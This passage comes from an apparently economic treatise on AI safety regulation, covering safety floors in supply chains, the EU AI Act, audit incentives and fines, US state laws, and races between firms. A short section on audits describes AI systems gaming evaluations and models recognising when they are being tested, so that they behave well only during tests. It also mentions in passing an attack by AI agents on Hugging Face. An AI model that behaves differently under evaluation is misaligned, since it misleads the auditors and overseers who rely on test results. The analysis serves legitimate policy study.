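For a single firm, a floor below the private level has no effect. The firm in the running example spends $32 million without any rule, so a floor of $25 million would not change its spending. A floor of $50 million would raise its spending to exactly $50 million.

This reasoning can fail when one firm builds on another's work. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a provider that develops a general-purpose model and a downstream firm that adapts it. The regulator first announces its minimum standards. The provider then decides how safe to make the model, and the downstream firm decides how much safety to add. Finally, they sell the product and share the revenue. Either firm can withdraw, in which case both get nothing.

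Suppose customers pay more for safer products, so each unit of final safety earns 2, which the two firms split equally. Adding safety costs a firm the square of the amount it adds, so 0.5 units cost 0.25 and 1 unit costs 1.

The downstream firm moves last. Each additional unit of safety brings it 1 in revenue, and its marginal cost reaches 1 once it has added 0.5, so it adds 0.5 however safe the model already is. The provider foresees this and makes the same calculation, so it also adds 0.5. Final safety is 1.0, and each firm earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

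Now the regulator requires the downstream firm to sell a product with safety of at least 0.9. The product already meets that standard, but the rule changes what would happen if the provider did no safety work. Without the rule, the downstream firm would add its usual 0.5, and the provider's half of the revenue would be only 0.5. With the rule, the downstream firm has to reach 0.9 alone. That costs it 0.81 and leaves it with 0.09, which is still better than not selling the product. The provider earns 0.9 without spending anything, so it stops working on safety, and final safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9.

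With these numbers, any floor between 0.75 and 1.0 reduces safety, by as much as a quarter when the floor is just above 0.75. If the floor is lower, the provider still contributes because it would lose too much revenue by doing nothing. If the floor is above 1.0, the provider has to contribute because the downstream firm would reject a model with no safety work in it.

| Rule | Provider adds | Downstream firm adds | Final safety | Provider earns | Downstream firm earns |
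|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Downstream firm must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Downstream firm must reach 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| Provider must reach 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Provider must reach 0.6 and final product 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The example fixes each firm's share of revenue at half. Laufer and colleagues also let the firms bargain over the split after they learn the regulations and before either invests. They solved 49,686 versions of the game with different floors and shares, and found cases of backfiring under all three bargaining rules they tried. If the firms in the example chose the split with the highest joint profit, the provider would get about 89% of the revenue under a floor of 0.9. It would then do half the safety work, but final safety would still be only 0.9.

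Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor just below the unregulated level backfires whenever costs rise with the square of the safety added and both firms get some of the revenue. The result also holds in a fuller version of the model, where the firms invest in performance as well as safety, if both would have invested in each without regulation.

That condition limits how far the result applies to catastrophes. If customers paid nothing for a kind of safety and firms had no other reason to provide it, a minimum standard would have no voluntary effort to displace and could only help. A standard is therefore more likely to backfire when it covers faults that customers notice, such as an agent exceeding its permissions, than when it covers harm that falls entirely on third parties.

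### Binding both firms

The last row of the table shows a rule that makes the product safer and both firms richer, even though a rule only takes options away. Each firm pays the whole cost of its own safety work and passes half of the benefit to the other, so both would gain if each did a little more. They could promise to do so, but once the provider had done its part, the downstream firm would earn more by going back to 0.5. The provider knows this, so it wouldn't keep its promise either.

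A law that binds both firms makes the promise credible. In the example, each firm would earn its highest profit, 1.0, if the law required a safety level of 1.0 from the provider and 2.0 in the final product. Even minimums of 1.5 and 3.0, which triple final safety, would leave both firms no worse off than without rules. More generally, Laufer and colleagues prove that small increases in safety above both firms' unregulated levels raise both firms' profits, as long as work on performance and work on safety don't affect each other's costs too strongly.

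They suggest this might help explain why some AI companies call for regulation. A company may also call for rules because they would hurt its rivals more, but the model doesn't include rivals. Both firms gain only because customers pay for the extra safety. If the benefit goes to outsiders, a binding minimum standard costs the firms money, so they have good reason to oppose it.

A minimum standard that binds only the provider cannot backfire in this model, but it can leave safety lower than standards on both firms would. In the example, it also slightly reduces the provider's profit.

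Binding both firms can still fail if the provider's floor is too low. With floors of 0.1 on the provider and 0.9 on the final product, the provider does the bare minimum and safety again falls to 0.9. A provider floor of 0.4 is enough to prevent this. Doing the minimum would then earn the provider 0.74, less than the 0.75 it earns at its original level of 0.5, so it stays at 0.5. A floor of 0.4 would have no effect by itself, since the provider already does more, but it prevents a weak downstream rule from reducing safety.

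### Why Tsoy finds no backfiring

Weak floors do not backfire in Tsoy's supply-chain model, and a floor can even make the provider contribute more. In the earlier example, with 100 customers, a floor of 150 useful data points per product would lead the provider to raise its contribution from 136 to 150. Tsoy attributes the contrast with Laufer and colleagues to their cost function and to the fact that they do not directly model downstream competition or how firms bargain. Tsoy does not test these differences separately.

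A downstream firm's cost function determines how it responds to the provider. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the first bit of extra safety is always cheap for the downstream firm, so it adds the same amount to a safe AI model as to a dangerous one. A safety floor makes the firm fill whatever gap the provider leaves below it. In Tsoy's model, every data point costs the same, so downstream firms already top up the provider's contribution to a fixed total without a rule. As long as they contribute, a weak floor gives the provider no new opportunity to leave work to them.

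The timing of the agreement also matters. If the firms agree on revenue shares in advance, a provider that neglects safety keeps its percentage. In Tsoy's model, the firms bargain over the fee after the provider has done its work, so a provider that does less has less to sell. Changing the contract alone removes backfiring from the example above. Suppose the downstream firm keeps the revenue and pays a flat fee, agreed after the provider's work, that splits the remaining gains equally. The provider then adds 0.5, the downstream firm adds 1.0, and any floor below 1.5 has no effect.

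Competition seems less important to the disagreement. In Tsoy's model, competition changes the total that downstream firms aim for, but they top up to it whether competition is weak or strong. Laufer and colleagues leave competition between downstream firms as an open question.

Both models are theoretical, so choosing between them requires evidence about how AI firms behave. Researchers could check whether businesses cut their own testing and filtering when a provider releases a safer model. If businesses cut back by about as much as the provider added, Tsoy's model fits better, and if they change nothing, the other model does. Researchers could also look at contracts. A business that subscribes to a finished model can judge its safety before agreeing to pay, as in Tsoy's model, while a partnership that fixes revenue shares before training begins is closer to the backfiring case.

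The most direct evidence would come from a rule that bound downstream firms in only one industry. Researchers could then see whether providers put less work into the safeguards that matter in that industry than into other safeguards. A provider that sells the same model to dozens of industries might not change its safeguards for one of them, which would suggest that narrow rules carry little risk of backfiring.

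Neither model allows for a downstream firm that makes a product less safe. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, can weaken the model's safeguards, especially if the provider has published the weights. A rule that bound only the provider would not cover that damage.

### The division of duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places duties on both kinds of firm, but often for different harms. Providers of general-purpose models must document them and tell the businesses that build on them about their abilities and limits, though some openly released models are exempt from parts of this. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce *systemic risks*, large-scale dangers such as help with weapons or loss of control. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more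 than 10²⁵ computing operations.

A business that builds a "high-risk" system on top of a model, such as software that ranks job applicants, will have separate duties. It will have to manage the system's risks, use suitable data, allow for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy.

For systemic risks, the main duty therefore falls on the provider. That fits the model, in which binding the provider alone doesn't backfire. It is also practical, because a recruitment company can't secure a developer's weights or remove dangerous knowledge from the developer's AI model.

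Biased hiring software is closer to the case that worried Laufer and colleagues. The downstream firm must meet a standard for the finished product, while the provider's main duty is to supply information. A provider might do less about bias in its general model and leave the problem to its customers. This would reduce safety only if providers had been working on bias beforehand, the standard was lower than the level of safety the market already produced, and the provider's income did not fall when its model got worse. Nobody has shown that all three conditions hold.

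The information duty may help with the last of them. If customers can compare how biased different models are, they can pay more for a less biased one, and a provider that neglects bias loses money. A modest minimum standard for the provider on the same harm, like the 0.4 in the example, would be a more direct remedy. The provider might have to test its model for common kinds of discrimination and correct serious failures, while the downstream firm remained responsible for the finished product.

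Under the Act, a downstream firm can also take on the provider's duties by changing a model enough. According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, this generally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. That test is easy to apply, but a small amount of fine-tuning can remove safeguards, so a firm could make a model much more dangerous while staying far below the threshold. If the firm used the model in a high-risk system, it would still have the duties that apply to that system.

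### Objections to standards

Standards can keep firms using old methods. Suppose someone invents a technique that doubles the effect of each safety dollar in the running example. If the law requires $78 million of effort, adopting the technique saves the firm only about $2 million, the reduction in its own expected loss. If the law caps the risk at 0.2%, the firm can comply for $39 million, so the technique is worth $39 million to it. A process rule that required the old method could be worse than either, because the firm might have to pay for both methods.

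An outcome rule also becomes outdated, but this costs society less. With the better technique, the cost-benefit target would be $46 million of effort and a risk of 0.1%. Keeping the old 0.2% ceiling would cost society about $3 million compared with that target. Keeping the old $78 million floor would cut the risk to 0.004%, but the extra $32 million of effort would prevent less than $10 million of expected harm, wasting about $23 million. Legislators can limit the problem by putting general requirements in the law and leaving the methods to technical standards, which are easier to revise. The AI Act does this, but the European standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline. Until they finish, firms have to guess what compliance will involve.

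Uniform standards also tend to favour large firms. Testing and paperwork that cost $10 million take 1% of revenue for a firm that earns $1 billion and 20% for one that earns $50 million. Some of the required spending is also wasted if the smaller firm's product is less dangerous. For a system whose accidents would do $1 billion of harm in total, the target is $32 million, and a $78 million floor would cost society $28 million more than that target.

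Exemptions for small firms reduce this burden. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for firms that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. But a small firm can build a dangerous system, and a growing one may arrange its business to stay below the threshold. In a supply chain, which firms a standard binds can matter more to a small firm than how strict the standard is. In the table above, a strict rule on the downstream firm alone leaves it with no profit and raises the provider's profit to 1.19, while rules on both firms achieve the same level of safety and split the gains evenly.

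The hardest objection to answer is that standards reward what regulators can measure. Laufer and colleagues assume that the regulator can observe safety directly, but a real regulator sees test results. Suppose that tests can detect the dangers behind half of the risk in the running example, and that the firm divides its $32 million equally between detectable and undetectable dangers. Each kind then contributes a risk of 1%. A standard that cut the detectable part to 0.1% would lower the total from 2% to 1.1% if the firm kept up its other safety work. But if safety engineers were scarce and the firm met the standard partly by moving $10 million of their time away from the undetectable dangers, the total would rise from 2% to 2.8%, even though the firm would pass its test.

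## Audits and enforcement

A firm that passes a safety test while its system becomes more dangerous will escape punishment unless someone looks beyond the test. The other instruments also depend on observation. Courts must trace harm to a firm and sometimes judge whether it took enough care, insurers must observe safety effort to reward it, and governments must estimate the risk they tax and check the safety work they subsidise.

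### When compliance pays

A profit-seeking firm obeys a rule if breaking it would cost more on average than it gains. If q is the chance of detection, F is the penalty and G is the gain from breaking the rule, the firm complies when

q × F ≥ G

Suppose the law requires the firm in the running example to reach the $78 million target, but the firm secretly stays at its private level and gains about $28 million. To deter this, the fine must be at least $112 million if the chance of detection is 25%, and at least $560 million if it is 5%.

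Regulators can save only so much money by replacing inspections with larger fines, because a firm can't pay more than it owns and inspectors make mistakes. Suppose a firm saves $28 million by skipping safety work, and inspectors catch 25% of firms that do this but also wrongly fine 5% of firms that comply. Complying then lowers the chance of a fine by only 20 percentage points, so the fine has to rise to $140 million. A firm that complied would expect to lose $7 million to wrongful fines, out of a profit of about $10 million. Inspecting before release allows smaller fines. If inspectors make the firms they catch do the missing work, a firm keeps the $28 million only when it escapes detection, and a fine of $84 million is enough if no compliant firms are fined.

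The EU's AI Act limits fines for providers of general-purpose models to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Treating a euro as a dollar, a provider with a turnover of €100 million faces a fine of at most €15 million, so if it gains $28 million by breaking a rule, it keeps at least $13 million even if detection is certain. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion faces a fine of up to €600 million, which is enough to deter the same violation even if the chance of detection is only 5%. If the chance is 25%, the maximum fine is enough to deter the violation only for firms with a turnover above about €3.7 billion.

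But a large firm may also have more to gain. If skipping a safety measure let it release its main product a month earlier, and that month were worth 1% of its annual turnover, the maximum fine would deter it only if the chance of detection were at least one in three.

### Who inspects and who pays

The law can give government inspectors the right to enter companies' premises and demand documents, and the state can pay them from taxes or an industry levy. But governments struggle to match AI companies' salaries, and inspectors may depend on the companies' cooperation. A June 2026 executive order encourages American developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days' access to a model before its release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The review is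 voluntary, and as of September the government had not published the framework for it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it.

Private auditors can pay market salaries and work for several developers, but each developer usually chooses and pays its own auditor. An industry body spreads the cost across its members. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Mark proposes one modelled on FINRA, which American brokerage firms fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. It could require expert testing before release. Every firm would have a seat on its board, alongside independent directors approved by the supervising agency. Mark concedes that the industry might capture such a body, but argues that companies already influence policy through lobbying that is harder to see.

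Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed a fourth arrangement in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). The government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators. Every AI company must hire one, and that regulator decides how its clients should reach the outcomes. Regulators compete on price and method, but they may not offer a laxer outcome. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) adds that the government must be able to judge the regulators' results well enough to make the threat of losing a licence realistic.

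Under this scheme, a regulator with a cheaper or more accurate test wins customers, so testing methods can improve without new legislation. But the government needs observable outcomes to judge regulators by. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which builds on the idea, suggests eventually counting incidents of injury or property damage. This works for frequent accidents but is slow to expose a lax regulator when accidents are rare. Suppose such a regulator oversees five models a year, each with a 2% risk of a serious accident instead of the permitted 0.2%. On average, ten years would pass before the first accident, and even then the government could not be sure that it was more than bad luck.

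The 2025 framework also acknowledges that the regulators' experts would probably come from the AI industry and might still own a stake in it. It discloses that Clark co-founded Anthropic, which the framework would cover.

### How to pay a regulator

A private regulator has reason to test badly if careful testing is expensive and companies prefer lenient regulators. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to study how a government could change this incentive.

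In the model, two AI firms race to develop a new capability under the same regulator. The regulator first chooses its quality. High quality means paying for staff and tools that detect an unsafe firm with, for example, a 60% probability, while low quality costs nothing extra and detects no unsafe firms. The firms see this choice and then decide whether to take safety precautions. Skipping them makes a firm faster but may cause a disaster that makes it lose the prize. The regulator slows down any unsafe firm it catches.

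The government cannot tell directly which regulators are high-quality. Under a *bounty*, it pays only regulators that catch unsafe firms. Under what Bova and colleagues call a *vigilant incentive*, it pays every regulator but takes the money back from any that let an unsafe firm through. The table gives a regulator's profit if being high-quality costs 1 and the payment is 1.2.

| How the firms behave | Bounty, high-quality | Bounty, low-quality | Vigilant incentive, high-quality | Vigilant incentive, low-quality |
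|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is high-quality | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most because firms adjust their behaviour to the regulator they face. Under a bounty, a regulator that invests in good tests deters its clients from taking risks, so it catches nobody and can't recover the cost of the tests. A bigger bounty doesn't help, since there is still nobody to catch. Regulators therefore stop investing, and the firms go back to taking risks. A vigilant incentive pays regulators for deterring violations, even when no firm breaks the rules.

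It doesn't completely solve the problem. If firms become safe out of habit, as in the first row, a regulator earns more by dropping its tests, and the firms may eventually notice. In simulations with 50 regulators and 50 firms that copy their more successful peers, many regulators invest in good tests where the tests would change firms' behaviour, but some do not.

If the government always discovers which regulators missed an unsafe firm, the vigilant payment must exceed the cost of good testing, which is 1 in the example. If it discovered only a quarter of the misses, a lazy regulator would keep its payment three times out of four, so the payment would have to exceed 4. The compliance condition applies to auditors as well as to the firms they audit, so regulatory markets reduce the inspection a government has to do but don't eliminate it. Bova and colleagues also see regulatory markets and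 government inspection as complements.

Bova and colleagues find that a single government regulator would reduce risk further than a market of private regulators with the same 60% detection rate. They still prefer the market, because the government regulator would also slow down firms whose risk-taking was worthwhile, whereas private regulators stop investing where tests deter nobody. This result depends partly on the assumptions that the government regulator can never relax its inspections and that the basic measure of social welfare is the sum of the AI firms' own payoffs. When they add harm to outsiders equal to 20% of the benefits of getting the technology early, excessive regulation stops being an important concern. The model therefore gives much less reason to prefer private regulators for catastrophic risks.

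### Auditors who depend on their clients

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 plants. Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particulates, while independent measurements found that 59% did.

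For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit, and their plants polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

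Bond ratings provide a similar comparison. In 1970, Moody's began charging bond issuers for its ratings, while Standard & Poor's continued to charge investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that Moody's gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's to the same bonds during those years. The difference disappeared once Standard & Poor's also charged issuers, because its ratings rose.

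Competition can make auditors more lenient, which is a risk for regulatory markets. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State. Testing stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. A licensing authority could counteract this by randomly repeating some tests, much as the researchers in Gujarat did.

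All this evidence comes from markets with simple measurements or many customers. AI auditors would have only a few large clients, so losing one could ruin them. They also need the client's models to do their work. METR's investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on Sen. Jerry McNerney's website. METR analysed the records with a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. This doesn't show that METR softened its findings, but a central fund could have paid for the credits.

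### What the rules require in late 2026

American states and the EU have chosen different combinations of inspection and penalty, and the companies have made promises of their own.

| Rule or promise | What is checked | Who checks | What failure can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation and, for the most capable models, management of systemic risks | European Commission, with outside experts if it wishes | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and withdrawal from the EU market |
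| Illinois SB 315 | Whether a large developer follows the law's framework rules and its own framework | Private auditor from 2028, while the attorney general enforces | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Publication of a framework, compliance with it, and incident reports | State officials, with no compulsory audit | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
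| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors' expertise and independence | State agency | An auditor can lose its official designation, and a developer can decline an audit |
| White House accord | Whether the company's own controls work | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee | No legal penalty |
| Embedded evaluators | Whatever the company agrees to show | Outside evaluators inside the company | No legal penalty |

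The European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself, or appoint independent experts to test it. A provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks the main rules, so it cannot reduce its maximum fine by withholding evidence. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

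Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report that the governor signed the bill on 6 July despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids making the auditor's payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor can see whatever it reasonably needs, though the developer may require the auditor to read the material on site and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

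These rules prevent open bribery, but the developer still selects the auditor each year and can replace one it finds too strict. Illinois could use the Gujarat method with few administrative changes. The law already charges large developers for the cost of running the system, so the state could collect audit fees in the same way and assign the auditors itself.

A more serious weakness is that the auditor compares the developer's conduct with a framework the developer wrote. The firm in the running example could therefore pass every audit at its private level if it had promised nothing better. If it promised a risk of 0.2% and broke that promise, the first fine could not exceed $1 million, which would leave it at least $27 million ahead. Even if detection were certain, the state would have to prove ten separate violations to cancel the gain. Skipping the audit counts as a violation under the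 same limits, so a developer whose audit would cost more than $1 million could save money by skipping it the first time.

Bad publicity might deter the firm more than the fine. A damning report would make compliance worthwhile by itself if lost sales reduced the firm's profit by $28 million. But that is almost a third of the $90 million the product earns, and customers have little reason to leave over a danger to strangers. The report would matter more if victims could use it in court after an accident. The Act gives them no new right to sue but leaves their existing rights intact.

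New York's fines have the same limits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. The law firm Akerman points out that neither state has a clear way to verify that developers follow their frameworks. Officials must rely on published documents, whistleblowers, and the developers' own incident reports. Levi and colleagues say these reports are due within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Another bill, now before the New York State Senate, would require annual verification and, from 2029, allow only state-accredited verifiers.

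California has instead begun to regulate the auditors. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations" and procedures for removing those that lack integrity or competence. AB 1405, which the governor signed on the same day, creates a public registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive. Neither law requires developers to hire these auditors. A developer might still want an audit for its customers or insurers, and a court may consider an audit as evidence after an accident, though the audit doesn't settle the case. The laws could also prepare a workforce for compulsory audits elsewhere. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that Illinois delayed its requirement until 2028, which gives auditors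 time to build expertise.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 goes beyond the Illinois law by asking auditors to assess whether a company's controls work. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor dangerous capabilities, empower an internal team to check the monitoring, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and report the results to an independent board committee. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor and no testing method, so each company can choose an examiner and a test that suit it. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements. Its text, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*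 (2026), says only that legislators might later turn the steps into law.

Two of the companies had already promised closer access. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could watch a model during training and see how staff use it, months before an ordinary auditor would receive the model. Such access can be useful. METR and Redwood's pilot review of OpenAI's systems, for example, uncovered several weaknesses in the company's monitoring.

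The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long used a similar method. It stations resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant and moves them after a few years so that they don't grow too close to the plant's staff. But these inspectors work for the government and have a legal right to be there. An AI company that dislikes what its embedded evaluators find can end the arrangement, unless a law or contract prevents it.

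### What an audit can measure

Even an honest auditor with full access cannot directly measure the chance of a rare disaster. Suppose a system performs a million sensitive tasks a year, and the regulator allows a 0.2% annual risk of a serious accident. The permitted failure rate is one in 500 million tasks. To be 95% confident that the system met this limit, an auditor would need about 1.5 billion realistic trials without a failure. Auditors must therefore infer the risk from indirect evidence, such as whether a model can help design a weapon and how often skilled testers get past its safeguards.

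Firms can then improve the score without making the system safer, as they could under a tax on estimated risk. Suppose the firm in the running example could do this by spending $5 million on training its system to pass the required tests. That would leave it about $23 million better off than real compliance would. If inspectors had a 25% chance of discovering this, the fine would have to be at least $92 million to deter it.

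Volkswagen similarly programmed its diesel cars to recognise the conditions of an official emissions test and turn the pollution controls fully on only then. Researchers who measured emissions on ordinary roads discovered that some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

An AI system may behave differently when tested, even if its developer never intended it to. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) examined whether models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model did much better than chance, though not as well as people. A model that can recognise a test might behave well only during tests, so a good result is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

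To make test results harder to fake, auditors can keep some tests secret, replace them often, and examine records of how customers and staff actually use the system. But a developer can't easily challenge a secret test it believes is wrong, and records of real use contain private information. Auditors can also compare test results with the developer's safety effort, since faking both would be harder.

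Much of the relevant information never appears in a test or a budget, and employees often learn it first. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied more than 200 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees had exposed more of them than either auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission had. The Commission now gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. Illinois protects AI developers' employees from retaliation and requires an anonymous reporting channel, but offers no reward. Even a 30% share of the state's maximum fine for a first violation would be $300,000, which is little compensation for risking a career at a leading AI company.

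## Racing between firms and policies that act on the race

A firm that wants to finish before its rivals may spend too little on safety, even if inspectors watch it closely and it pays for all the harm it causes. A *race* is competition in which being first is so profitable that firms give up safety for speed.

Suppose the firm in the running example is liable for the full $10 billion, and the first firm to release this kind of system wins an extra $500 million. Because safety work takes time, suppose also that each $1 million spent on it lowers the firm's chance of being first by 0.2 percentage points, which reduces its expected winnings by $1 million. The firm then spends $64 million on safety instead of the $78 million target, and the remaining risk doubles to 0.4%. With a prize of $2 billion, it would spend $46 million and leave a risk of 1%.

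When a firm loses the prize by investing in safety, the lost winnings are a cost to the firm but not to society, because another firm collects the prize. Liability corrects how much the firm gains from preventing accidents, but it doesn't remove this extra cost of safety.

### Early release or more testing

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study how competition affects when firms release their systems. In their model, a firm can release its system in the first of two periods, or spend that period testing it and then decide whether to release it. An early release shows everyone whether the system is safe, because an unsafe system causes an accident and the firm withdraws it. Tests never identify a safe system as dangerous, but they can fail to detect a dangerous one.

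With only one firm, let B be its profit from a safe system, C the benefit to consumers beyond what they pay, D the total harm from a dangerous system, and L the part of that harm the firm pays for. The firm chooses the same timing as society would if

(D − L)/L = C/B

The firm then ignores harm and benefits in the same proportion, so the two cancel out. In the running example, users gain $50 million and the firm earns $90 million, so the right liability is about $6.4 billion. At that level the firm releases its useful product and makes a profit of about $0.6 million, whereas full liability would stop the release. But the firm would spend only $69 million on safety, $9 million below the target. Choi and colleagues' model avoids this drawback because its firms choose only when to release, not how much to spend on safety.

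A second firm can distort the timing of release even if liability is set correctly. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a system, if safe, earns $100 million per period and gives users another $20 million in benefits. There is a 10% chance that the system is dangerous, in which case it does $1.2 billion of harm and the developer pays $1 billion, as the formula requires. Two firms have such similar technology that their systems are either both safe or both dangerous, and one period of testing would reveal which.

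An early release loses money in the first period, because it earns $90 million in expectation and costs $100 million in liability. If both firms wait, they split the second period's profits and expect $45 million each. But a firm that releases a safe system one period before its rival keeps 70% of the market afterwards. The table shows a firm's expected profit over both periods.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
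|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | $45 million | $27 million |
| Firm releases early | $53 million | $40 million |

Each firm earns more by releasing early, whatever its rival does, so both release early. If both had waited, each would have made $45 million instead of $40 million, and society as a whole would have been $12 million better off.

Raising liability to the full $1.2 billion helps but may not be enough. Releasing early now pays only $33 million if the rival waits, so a firm that expects its rival to wait would wait too. But if the rival releases early, a firm makes $30 million by also releasing early and $27 million by waiting, so two firms that expect each other to rush will still rush. Choi and colleagues attribute this outcome to the "fear of missing out".

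Similar technology makes a race more likely. A head start is worth most when both firms' systems are safe, because the rival would otherwise take half the market. Both are safe more often when they share strengths and flaws. In the example, the head start has an expected value of $18 million, compared with $16 million if the systems' dangers were unrelated. If each system had a 50% chance of being dangerous, similarity would double the head start's expected value.

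Similarity can also make firms wait too long. Suppose liability is $1.4 billion, tests catch only three-quarters of dangerous systems, and a firm that releases early keeps 55% of the market. If one firm released early, the other would learn from that release whether its own system was safe. In expectation, the early firm would lose about $0.5 million and the other would make about $40 million. If both waited, they would make only $29 million between them, because their tests might miss a dangerous system. An early release would therefore raise their combined profit, but each firm would prefer that the other release first.

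### Setting liability, then weakening the race

Choi and colleagues propose two steps for when the harm from a dangerous system would be very large. The government first sets liability according to the formula, so that what is best for the firms as a group is also best for society. It then weakens the race by reducing the advantage of an early release and the similarity between systems.

In the example with $1 billion of liability, two patient firms would stay patient only if the early firm's share fell from 70% to below 61%. The temptation to rush disappears completely only below about 56%. Choi and colleagues suggest public support for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and more computing power and data for academic researchers, who might develop different approaches. Early firms also benefit from customers' reluctance to switch, so a rule that let businesses move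 their data and settings to a rival could help.

Another option is a *windfall clause*, under which firms promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits from AI. This makes winning less valuable without requiring a regulator to judge which system is safe. But this only works if firms believe that the winner will keep the promise after becoming far richer than everyone else.

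Choi and colleagues also see a case for regulating releases directly, as the EU AI Act does, because two firms can rush merely out of fear of each other. Their model is reassuring only about dangers that always become apparent in the first period and come from systems the firm can always withdraw. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, so using such models to weaken a race could undermine the assumption that makes early release tolerable.

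### How the number of competitors affects the risk

Much of this literature follows *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the same model. In the model, each firm has some level of capability and gives up some speed for safety. The fastest firm wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how much safety the winner chose. Enmity, e, measures how much firms mind losing to a rival. When e is 0, firms don't care who wins as long as there is no disaster, and when e is 1, they consider losing as bad as a disaster.

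If the firms know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader's safety level is

Δ/e

up to a maximum of 1, which means no risk. Beyond that level, the second firm would gain by cutting corners to overtake. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.6 and a 40% chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. A close race is dangerous because the leader can't afford to slow down.

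In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

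When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so the firm may as well try to win.

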